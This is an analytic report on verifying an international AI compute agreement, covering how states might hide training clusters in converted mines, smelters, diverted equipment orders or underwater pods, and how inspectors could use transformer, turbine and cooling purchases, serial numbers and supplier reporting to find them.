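In June 2024 the American company Core Scientific agreed to convert about 200 megawatts of its Bitcoin mining capacity for CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors. It planned to move the mining machines to its other sites and reuse the land and power supply. Bitcoin machines need little besides electricity and moving air. They tolerate heat and dust, lose no work in a power cut, and send very little data. A mine therefore already has transformers and switchgear but usually lacks chillers, battery backup and a fast network, which Core Scientific had to add.

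Converting a site can also involve a lot of construction. Core Scientific's project in Denton, Texas, ran months late, partly because bad weather kept contractors from pouring concrete. Satellite images could have revealed that construction even without purchase records.

A converted cryptocurrency mine can't use all of its grid capacity for computing. Galaxy Digital bought the Helios mine in West Texas in 2022 and later leased the site to CoreWeave. The first phase allots about 200 megawatts of grid power for 133 megawatts of computing equipment, and much of the difference goes to cooling and reserve capacity. At that ratio, a 150-megawatt mine could hold about two-thirds of the reference cluster.

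The Australian company IREN had to build less in British Columbia, where it put air-cooled Nvidia processors into halls it had built for Bitcoin mining. This precedent is more worrying because someone hiding older, air-cooled processors in a cold climate might not have to order transformers or chillers.

Old industrial sites vary in how much usable infrastructure they come with. xAI's site in Memphis had a building but very little grid power. TeraWulf built its Lake Mariner campus beside a closed coal-fired power station in New York State and took over a transmission connection sized for the station. The campus first housed Bitcoin machines, and TeraWulf later put up new buildings for AI. Cooling infrastructure can also predate the computers. In Hamina, Finland, Google turned a paper mill into a data center and cools it with seawater from the mill's old tunnel.

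Aluminum smelters are the closest match to the reference cluster in power demand. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 100,000 tons a year draws about 160 megawatts. A data center could reuse the main transformers but not the rectifiers, which supply the smelter's furnaces with direct current. It would still need smaller transformers near the computer halls, cooling equipment and network equipment. A former Alcoa smelter in Massena, New York, has become a Bitcoin mine.

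To cover such sites, an agreement could require states to list every closed or operating facility with a connection above a set threshold, for example 10 megawatts, and explain what each one does. Inspectors could then check whether a facility has stopped buying the materials it needs. A 100,000-ton smelter uses about 200,000 tons of alumina a year, so if one stopped buying alumina but still drew 160 megawatts, its operator would need to explain how it was using the power. Inspectors could also check whether a declared Bitcoin mine shuts down when electricity is expensive, as mines often do, since the owner of a training cluster would rather keep it running.

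A repurposed site is harder to detect if it runs a cluster while continuing its original business. A large smelter could close one of its production lines, use the power for a cluster, and keep buying alumina for the others. Inspectors would have to compare its output with its electricity use fairly precisely, and the smelter might falsify both figures.

### The turbines sold for Taman

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the peninsula got about 80 percent of its electricity from mainland Ukraine. Moscow decided that August to build two gas-fired power plants there. EU sanctions barred European companies from supplying the plants, and Russian manufacturers did not make turbines of the size the energy ministry wanted. Using many smaller Russian turbines would have cost about 40 percent more, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Siemens chose to ignore the obvious*, a chronology compiled from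 tenders, company records and news reports.

In March 2015 Technopromexport, a subsidiary of the state corporation Rostec, ordered turbines from a joint venture in which Siemens held 65 percent. The contract designated them for a new plant in Taman, Russia, across a narrow strait from Crimea, and prohibited their use in Crimea. Technopromexport did not hold a public tender, so the deal did not appear in the usual procurement records.

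The secret lasted less than four months. At the end of June 2015 the Russian business daily Vedomosti cited sources who said the Taman plant was a ploy and the turbines would go to Crimea. Siemens replied that it had no reason to believe this.

Public documents gave it several reasons to check. In January 2016, the government cut the planned capacity of the Taman plant from 660 megawatts to 450. The four turbines and their steam turbines added up to 940 megawatts, exactly the combined capacity planned for the two Crimean plants. In June 2016, a competition to build the Taman plant ended with no proposals.

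The tender documents revealed even more. In January 2016 a Technopromexport company invited bids for control systems at the Crimean plants in Sevastopol and Simferopol. It canceled the tenders in March and published nearly identical ones for "Taman1" and "Taman2". The Taman1 papers had the same contract number and date as those for Sevastopol. Of the 730 purchases the company planned from August 2015, 666 were for Crimea and six for Taman.

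This was a second company, with the same address and almost the same name as the original buyer. The first Technopromexport, Siemens' customer, had resold the turbines to it in October 2015 and later went bankrupt. The new owner had never signed a contract with Siemens.

Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet with a stake in the matter, concludes that Siemens very probably broke the sanctions on purpose. Its evidence is circumstantial, and Siemens has always said its customer deceived it. But the chronology shows that an outsider could have spotted the mismatch in capacity well before Siemens delivered the turbines in the summer of 2016.

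*Siemens sees itself as a victim in the Crimean affair* (Bushuev, 2017) reports the company's claim that it saw the first reliable signs of a breach only in September 2016, and stopped all deliveries when it learned that construction at Taman was on hold. By then the turbines had left, but Siemens could still withhold auxiliary parts. According to a source quoted in the Russian press, Siemens asked for proof that the turbines were in the Taman area, and a delegation visited them that autumn, though a visit could establish their location only for that day.

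### Found by photograph

Photographs and video posted online on June 29, 2017 showed what looked like Siemens turbines in Sevastopol. Days later, a source close to the project told Reuters that two turbines had arrived by sea and that they were a model only Siemens and its subsidiaries make (Fox Business' *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*). Reuters reporters then saw what appeared to be two more on the dock at Feodosia, according to DW's *Russia appears to deliver more Siemens turbines to Crimea* (2017).

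The new owner said it had bought four turbines secondhand and modernized them in Russia. Its tender documents called them "TPE-180", a model nobody had heard of. On July 21, Siemens confirmed that all four of its turbines were in Crimea and that someone had modified them locally.

The newspaper's sources had given two years' warning, and the purchase records had supported them, but the matter was settled only when people saw the turbines. The head of Siemens in Russia had said in 2016 that the turbines, at 15 meters long, would be visible from space, but people on the ground noticed them first, after they had arrived.

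### Courts, sanctions and a year's delay

Siemens sued in Moscow to get the turbines back. Meduza's *A Moscow court says Russia doesn't have to give back the four* (2017) reports that the court rejected the claim, but also rejected Technopromexport's request to strike out the contract clauses that banned the turbines' use in Crimea. The turbines therefore stayed in Crimea even though the ban remained valid. Interfax-Ukraine's *Court confirms dismissal of Siemens lawsuit in Crimean turbines case* reports that a Russian appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2018.

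The EU responded within weeks of the discovery. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1417* (Council of the European Union, 2017) sanctioned two energy ministry officials, the head of Technopromexport, both companies of that name, and the control-systems firm Interautomatika. The United States sanctioned three people and two entities connected with the transfer in January 2018 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Additional Individuals and Entities*, 2018).

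German prosecutors took much longer, charging five people in March 2024 with helping to export the turbines from Hamburg to St. Petersburg while knowing they would end up in Crimea, according to Reuters' *Germany charges five with helping illegal turbine sales to Crimea* (2024). A year later, a Hamburg court sent two former Siemens executives to trial and dropped the case against the other three for lack of evidence. Prosecutors appealed that decision, as The Edge Malaysia's *Two ex-Siemens execs to be tried in Germany over Russia sanctions violations* (2025) reports.

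None of this kept the power plants from opening. Siemens had refused to help with installation, commissioning or warranty work, though Interautomatika, in which it then held 45.7 percent, was reportedly doing some of that work (UNIAN's *Firm part owned by Siemens hired to help install turbines in Crimea*). Specialists thought the turbines would be hard to start without Siemens, but Russia tested the first one in June 2018 (The Moscow Times' *Russia Test Fires Sanctions Busting Crimea Turbine*, 2018). The first units entered service in October 2018, according to TASS, and both plants were running at full capacity by March 2019 (Reuters' *Putin, in Crimea for Annexation Anniversary, Launches Power Stations*, 2019).

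Technopromexport originally promised the two units at Sevastopol for September 2017 and March 2018, so the project finished about a year late. Some of the delay came from the long search for turbines, which included failed talks with an Iranian manufacturer. Refusing service probably delayed Russia by months at most. It would delay the owner of a diverted transformer even less, since a transformer has no control software to unlock and ordinary electrical contractors can connect it.

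### Checking deliveries

After the affair, Siemens changed its rules so that it would ship turbines to Russia only once it had confirmed that the customer could install them at the agreed site. Its own staff would control the delivery and place each unit on its foundation. Under these rules, Siemens would not have shipped the Taman turbines, because the site had no foundation for them.

An AI agreement could apply the same rule to large transformers and turbines. Manufacturers would ship a unit only to a site that was ready for it, and an inspector would record its serial number there. This would probably stop a diversion like the one to Crimea. But it would be unpopular, because customers facing long waits often want to take delivery early and store the unit until they need it.

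A delivery check doesn't prevent the owner from moving the equipment later, so inspectors would have to return or monitor it remotely. Turbine makers can monitor their turbines remotely if their customers let them. In July 2017, days after the photographs appeared, a Russian news outlet reported that the energy ministry would bar foreign manufacturers from directly accessing data from their turbines in Russia. They would receive only data processed by Russian centers. The ministry's source called this a general security measure unrelated to Crimea.

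Baker and colleagues point out that a state's failure to cooperate with verification could itself count as a violation of an agreement, as it can under nuclear agreements. Inspectors could then object to a refused visit without proving where a turbine had gone. But a state with no hidden data center might still refuse a visit for other reasons, such as to protect a military base. If members treated every refusal as cheating, few states would sign.

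Serial numbers help because they stay with the equipment when it changes owners. They would have linked the turbines to Siemens' original sale even after the resale and the new model name. The owner can replace a nameplate, but an expert can often recognize a large machine by its design, as people did in Sevastopol. Chillers and diesel generators are made in long production runs, so one with a false nameplate would be much harder to identify.

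### Extra units at a declared site

The Taman order was also too big for its stated purpose. A company with a real, declared data center could over-order on a smaller scale and send the surplus elsewhere.

A declared campus of 1 gigawatt needs about 1,050 MVA of transformers, or fourteen units of 80 MVA. If its owner ordered sixteen, anyone reading the contract would assume the extra two were spares, but those two could supply the entire reference cluster. Extra chillers would be similarly hard to spot, and extra transceivers even harder, because a campus that size would buy millions and nobody outside could say exactly how many it needed.

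Inspectors could compare the equipment suppliers delivered to each declared site with the equipment found there. A shortage might be the first sign of an undeclared site. Large transformers are easy to count. If two of sixteen were missing, anyone walking around the site would notice, and the owner would have to show where they had gone. Missing transceivers would be harder to detect, because a 1 percent discrepancy would be normal on a busy site, and 1 percent of several million could be a useful fraction of what a hidden cluster needs.

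A group of companies could also spread the surplus among many sites, so that each had only one transformer more than it needed. Inspectors who visited a single site would find nothing odd. To detect the surplus, they would have to add up the records for the whole group, including its contractors.

Buying through intermediaries makes this harder. Chip smugglers have long used chains of shell companies, and the two Technopromexports show that a state can do much the same with a single extra company. An agreement could require the owner of a registered transformer or turbine to report any resale, and hold the original buyer responsible until someone had confirmed the new location. That would at least deter private companies, though it would not have deterred Technopromexport, whose original buyer went bankrupt and whose parent was the Russian state.

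### Hiding places that need special equipment

Some ways of hiding a data center would require unusual purchases. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed is technically possible for a state that cares more about secrecy than cost. The cluster would need sealed steel hulls, submarine cables and ships to put everything in place, but no chillers or cooling towers, because the sea would remove the heat.

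The researchers assume 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each for a load of 150 to 200 megawatts. No fully submerged data center has demonstrated that much power per pod. Microsoft's Project Natick, which operated off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, put 864 servers in a 240-kilowatt module. Matching the reference cluster would take 625 such modules.

Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the researchers assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could manufacture pressure vessels for underwater data centers. Satellites already monitor such yards. Around 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and probably no more than half of them can handle the power cables that these pods would need. Most commercial ships broadcast their position, and radar satellites can look for those that switch off their transponders.

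Shipyards may be less of a bottleneck than these numbers suggest. The researchers warn that factories could one day mass-produce the capsules. They also describe a design by the American company Subsea Cloud that fills each pod with a non-conductive fluid at the same pressure as the sea, so the walls can be weaker. The researchers couldn't confirm that any of these pods was operating. At about 1 megawatt per 20-foot container, the reference cluster would need 150 containers and up to 5,000 cubic meters of fluid, minus the volume of the servers. An order for that much specialized fluid might be easier to notice than the containers.

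China could also plausibly explain a large order as commercial. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centers, and its long-term target for the site off Hainan is 100 modules, about as many pods as the hidden cluster would need. The researchers argue that a secret training site would look different from a commercial one, partly because it would need much more networking and maintenance. An inspector would need to know the designs to see that difference in a shipyard.

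Maintenance is the biggest difficulty. The network needs repairs by hand throughout a long training run, which nobody can do in a sealed pod on the seabed. The owner could install many spare connections and processors, but that would mean buying even more equipment. The owner could also raise the pods regularly for repair, but repeated visits by ships to the same patch of sea would probably attract attention.

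The researchers conclude that underwater data centers are a comparatively unlikely way to cheat. They consider a mine or excavated cavern much easier to maintain, and a disguised industrial building easier still, partly because workers coming and going would look normal there. They concede that buildings on land may be easier to find once they are running. Stockpiling could also help a state that chose to build at sea, because it would avoid much of the risk if it finished laying its cables before an agreement took effect.

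### What each route leaves exposed

| Route | What purchase records would probably miss | What inspectors might still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | First orders for anything the state stored | Turbine parts, transformers leaving a warehouse |
| Former Bitcoin mine | Transformers and switchgear | Chillers and network equipment |
| Former smelter or factory | Main transformers, sometimes cooling | Smaller transformers, network equipment, a fall in purchases of raw materials |
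| Diverted order | The real user and destination | An empty foundation at the named site, matching equipment ordered for another place |
| Over-ordering by a declared site | The purpose of the surplus | Large units missing from the declared site |
| Underwater site | Chillers and cooling towers, which it does not need | Pressure vessels, power cables, specialized fluid, ships |

The routes are more effective together. An owner who moved 100,000 old H100s, along with their switches and transceivers, into former Bitcoin mines would already have the network and the main power supply, so the largest remaining purchase would be cooling.

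## Which purchases give the earliest and most reliable warning

For a state that imports its equipment, large transformers give the earliest useful warning, while coolant distribution units are the most specific to AI. No item is both early and specific. Combining several signs helps less than it would if they were independent, because a legitimate data center produces all of them too. Inspectors would learn more by looking for equipment that no known site accounts for.

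### Fifty false alarms for one hidden project

Suppose 1,000 organizations make large equipment purchases in a year, and one of them is building a hidden data center. Suppose also that a warning sign catches 80 percent of hidden projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other buyers. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The sign would flag 0.8 hidden projects on average and about 50 innocent buyers, so a flagged buyer has a 1.6 percent chance of running a hidden project. That chance rises quickly if inspectors act only on buyers who show two or three independent signs together.

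| Signs required | Hidden projects flagged | Innocent buyers flagged | Chance that a flagged buyer is hiding a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 | 0.8 ÷ 50.75 = 1.6% |
| Two | 0.8² = 0.64 | 999 × 0.05² = 2.50 | 0.64 ÷ 3.14 = 20% |
| Three | 0.8³ = 0.51 | 999 × 0.05³ = 0.12 | 0.51 ÷ 0.64 = 80% |

Requiring three signs has a cost, because it misses almost half of the hidden projects.

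The signs are not independent, which is a bigger problem. Anyone who builds a data center buys transformers, chillers and network equipment, usually within a couple of years and for one address. An analyst who has already seen the transformers therefore learns little from seeing the chillers.

Suppose 20 of the 999 innocent buyers are building ordinary data centers, which trigger each sign as often as the hidden one does. The other 979 buyers trigger the signs independently, at a rate that keeps false alarms at 50 per sign. Two signs now give a 4.4 percent chance of guilt instead of 20 percent, and three give 4.7 percent instead of 80 percent. Further signs can't raise the chance above 1 in 21, because they only show that the buyer is building a data center.

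Misses are correlated as well. A builder who reuses an old smelter or buys through a state utility may avoid several signs at once.

A list of known data centers would help more than a fourth sign. If inspectors could use it to rule out the 20 ordinary data centers, two signs would imply a 35 percent chance of guilt, and three would imply a 93 percent chance. The list would have to include data centers that do no AI work, which an AI agreement might not otherwise require states to declare.

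Ordinary and hidden data centers both need chillers, so it would also help to have evidence that an ordinary one wouldn't explain, such as a link to missing AI chips or an employee's report of a secret project.

### Equipment that no known site explains

Inspectors can apply the same idea to quantities by adding up the equipment delivered to a country, subtracting what they can find at declared data centers and other users' sites, and investigating the remainder.

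Suppose a country imports 12,000 MVA of large transformers over three years. Utilities report installing 7,000 MVA, declared data centers 3,000 and industry 1,700, which leaves 300 MVA unaccounted for. That is enough to cover the reference cluster's three transformers, which total 240 MVA including the spare.

Each figure has a margin of error. Suppose it is 1 percent (120 MVA) for deliveries, 2 percent (60 MVA) for data centers, 5 percent (350 MVA) for utilities and 10 percent (170 MVA) for industry. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 410 MVA. The true remainder could be anything from zero to 710 MVA, and the upper end would be enough for almost three reference clusters.

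Most of that uncertainty comes from the utilities, so inspectors should visit substations before they recount data centers. If the visits cut the utilities' margin to 1 percent and industry's to 2 percent, the combined margin would fall to about 155 MVA, leaving a remainder of at least 145 MVA that would need explaining. With serial numbers, inspectors could also ask about three or four particular transformers.

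Coolant distribution units have fewer users whose purchases must be subtracted from the total, but small errors still matter. If a country's declared sites had 3,000 one-megawatt units, a 1 percent counting error would be 30 units, which is as many as the Rubin version of the reference cluster needs.

Inspectors should subtract only installed equipment. Otherwise, a state could announce large data centers, attribute surplus equipment to them and never build them. A long delay would not look suspicious, since some of the Chinese projects that Strider and SCSP counted have phases up to ten years away.

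The comparison also works for a single buyer. In a chip-smuggling case that Epoch AI describes, US prosecutors alleged that a front company had bought far more servers from Supermicro than it could store or use.

### Scoring the items

The table scores each item from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on the six tests of an indicator. The scores are judgments based on the market evidence for each item. Where a column has two numbers, the first is for a state that imports the item and the second is for a state that makes it domestically.

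| Item | Project can't do without it | Few innocent buyers | Few makers | Ordered early | Visible to outsiders | Hard to replace or relabel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 0 | 1 | 8 / 6 |
| Gas turbines above 25 MW | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 / 0 | 0 | 7 / 5 |
| Coolant distribution units | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 6 / 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 / 1 | 0 | 6 / 5 |
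| Switchgear and breakers | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Network switches | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Optical transceivers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Chillers and cooling towers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 3 / 2 |
| Gas engines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 3 / 2 |
| Diesel generators | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 3 / 2 |

Transformers rank first because a new 150-megawatt site on the transmission grid needs them and they are hard to move once installed. But many buyers have no hidden AI compute, so inspectors would have to trace each unit to its destination.

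Gas turbines are easier to trace because only about 1,500 are sold worldwide each year. But a project with a grid connection doesn't need one, so it could be absent from even a complete record of turbine sales.

Coolant distribution units are the most specific indicator of AI compute among the items a data-center builder orders separately. But they rank third because air-cooled H100 clusters don't use them and a capable state could assemble its own from ordinary pumps and heat exchangers.

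High-bandwidth memory has the same total but points to secret chip production. An unexplained purchase would stand out now because chip-production inputs are so scarce that some customers offer double the regular price, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

Network switches and transceivers are bought mostly for data centers, but ordinary cloud companies need them too, and they arrive late in construction. Switchgear is mainly useful for checking whether a buyer will actually install a transformer.

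Chillers, gas engines and diesel generators rank last because so many ordinary buildings have them. Chillers should rank higher at a reused industrial site, where they may be the first large purchase.

The totals for domestically made equipment are too high, because a purchase that no outsider can see gives outsiders no warning, however early or specific it is. In China's case, foreign governments could track imports of memory and lasers, but could not use either to locate a particular data center. Learning more would require inspectors inside the country, who would probably do best to start with transformers.

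The purchases that give the earliest warning are less specific to AI than later ones. A builder may order transformers one to two and a half years before delivery, and large turbines three to five years before. It orders chillers about a year before the data center opens, and coolant distribution units and transceivers usually later. An inspector could therefore suspect many projects two years before they open, but would probably not know which involved AI until the last few months.

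### Who could see each purchase

| Signal | Access needed if the state imports the item | Access needed if it makes the item at home |
|---|---|---|
| Order for a transformer or turbine | The foreign maker's order book | An informant or intercepted messages |
| Delivery of a transformer or turbine | Customs declarations | Inspectors at the factory or the site |
| Coolant distribution units, switches, transceivers | Makers' and distributors' customer lists | Inspectors or intelligence |
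| Chillers and cooling towers | Customer lists, or satellite images once installed | Satellite images once installed |
| High-bandwidth memory | Records of the three large makers | Inspectors at memory and packaging plants |

Public data can expose a company that applies for permits, but a government can keep its own project out of public records. Trade data also records only some of what crosses a border. C4ADS (2026) used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia processors between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The Supermicro case alone allegedly involved $2.5 billion of diverted servers, nearly 190 times as much.

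Electricity records would be a useful second check once a purchase had drawn attention to an address. Scher and colleagues consider these records less sensitive than other intelligence and easier to share with foreign inspectors. But obtaining them requires the utility's cooperation, and a steady load doesn't prove that a site is doing AI. Cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

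### What a reporting rule would look like

An agreement could require suppliers to report these sales instead of leaving inspectors to find them. Baker and colleagues think that using supplier information would need no significant research.

A limited rule might cover transformers above 40 MVA, gas turbines above 25 megawatts and coolant distribution units of a megawatt or more. The maker would report each unit's serial number, capacity and delivery address, then report again if it learned the unit had moved. Buyers would report resales. Prices and technical drawings could stay private.

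Suppliers should report every sale above the threshold, not just the ones they find suspicious. A salesperson can't tell a hidden AI project from a cryptocurrency mine, and a company that faces fines for failing to report a hidden project would probably report any sale it had doubts about. Reporting every sale also means that suppliers don't have to accuse their customers.

A computer could compare the reports with a register of known sites and show inspectors only the reports that don't match. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on AI workloads should reveal similarly little, ideally only whether the declared work complied with the rules.

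Reporting orders would give more warning than reporting deliveries, but it would reveal companies' plans years in advance. One compromise would be to report deliveries in full, and orders only when the customer hasn't named a site within, say, six months.

Scher and colleagues propose that foreign inspectors check samples of chip sales records instead of all of them. Sampling would work poorly for detecting a purchase of three transformers. If inspectors checked a random 10 percent of the records, they would have a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of seeing at least one of the three. They would have to check half of the records to raise that to 88 percent. Sampling is better suited to testing whether a manufacturer reports honestly.

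### Secrets and false accusations

A list of every large transformer in a country would show an enemy which substations to attack and which ones lack spares. It would also reveal power supplies at military bases. Companies would worry that their competitors could learn where they planned to build.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better analysis makes this problem worse. Combined with satellite images and hiring data, supply-chain records that look harmless on their own could reveal how fast a state can mobilize computing power. Stored records could also reveal more as analytical tools improve. States that fear this share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads their rivals to demand more access.

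Daley's partial remedy is to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For transformers, that could mean storing the register inside each country and letting foreign inspectors query one serial number at a time, with a log that both sides can read. The inspectors would also need to confirm that the host had not edited the register. They could compare it with foreign makers' records, but not for equipment made in the host country.

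False accusations are the other main harm. In the one-sign example, about 50 innocent buyers a year would come under suspicion. Some would lose time explaining themselves, and a company's reputation could suffer if the suspicion leaked. An accusation against a government site could cause a diplomatic dispute.

Inspectors could also check only as many leads as states allow them visits. Daley recalls that during the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. If inspectors chose at random among the 51 or so buyers in the one-sign example, seven visits would give them about an 11 percent chance of reaching the hidden project, and three visits about 5 percent. If they first set aside known data centers and required two signs, they would have about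 two leads a year and could visit both, with a 64 percent chance of finding the project.

Most leads shouldn't need a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive access. A letter asking for clarification is a reasonable response to a suspicion that has a 1.6 percent chance of being correct, and an honest buyer could usually answer it with a photograph and an address. In extreme cases, they suggest switching off the suspect's declared clusters during an investigation. This would pressure a state but would not stop a hidden cluster from running.

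### Would chips or insiders be a better use of the effort?

Critics could accept all of this and still argue that inspectors should track AI chips instead. The chips have few makers and few other uses, so tracking them would produce fewer false leads.

Employees could be better sources than purchase records because they may know what a building is for. One credible witness could establish its purpose when several equipment orders had left it unclear. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews simple enough to use on short notice.

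Equipment purchases are least useful as a warning when an agreement covers very small clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the nonprofit MIRI, considers a state that spreads training across tens of thousands of small sites connected by the internet. Each site could stay below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty drafted by MIRI's Scher and colleagues, and 16 H100s draw only about 19 kilowatts. MIRI proposes also limiting each cluster's high-bandwidth memory, which would force the evader to use about five times as many sites. To detect them, it relies on chip tracking, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, since technicians would have to visit every site.

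But chip tracking would leave some chips unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If that were true of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten start from, about 300,000 would be missing, enough for roughly three reference clusters. That number could be much larger by 2029. A reader's comment on the project's follow-up post to *Plan A* quotes a median estimate that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents before a deal, although a reply notes that this figure does not account for later detection.

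Smuggling shows how large the gap can be. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 equals about a third of the country's AI compute. This probably overstates the gap under an agreement, because China had no duty to help enforce American export controls. Still, any register would start out missing many of those chips.

Another reason to watch equipment is that supplier reports could start before secure hardware is ready, because manufacturers already keep the records. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing servers would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five.

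Supplier monitoring can also help inspectors find insiders. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may replace many of the researchers who could report a violation, but they expect that people will still build and maintain data centers. Inspectors could use a transformer's purchase record to identify electricians to interview.

Most of the money should therefore go to tracking chips and getting information from insiders. Scher and Thiergart similarly favor tracking chips, but expect an agreement to benefit from watching data-center construction as well. Supplier reporting seems worth adding if the agreement concerns large clusters, the suspected state imports its equipment, and the reporting covers only a few kinds of large machine. If the threshold is as low as 16 H100-equivalents, or the state makes all its own equipment and refuses inspectors, the staff who would handle those reports would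 do better looking for missing chips.

The rule might not have to be permanent. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if an agreement successfully tracks all new chips, inspectors need to search only for chips made before it began. Reporting could end once those chips were too old or too few to matter, but better algorithms would delay that date by making old chips more useful.
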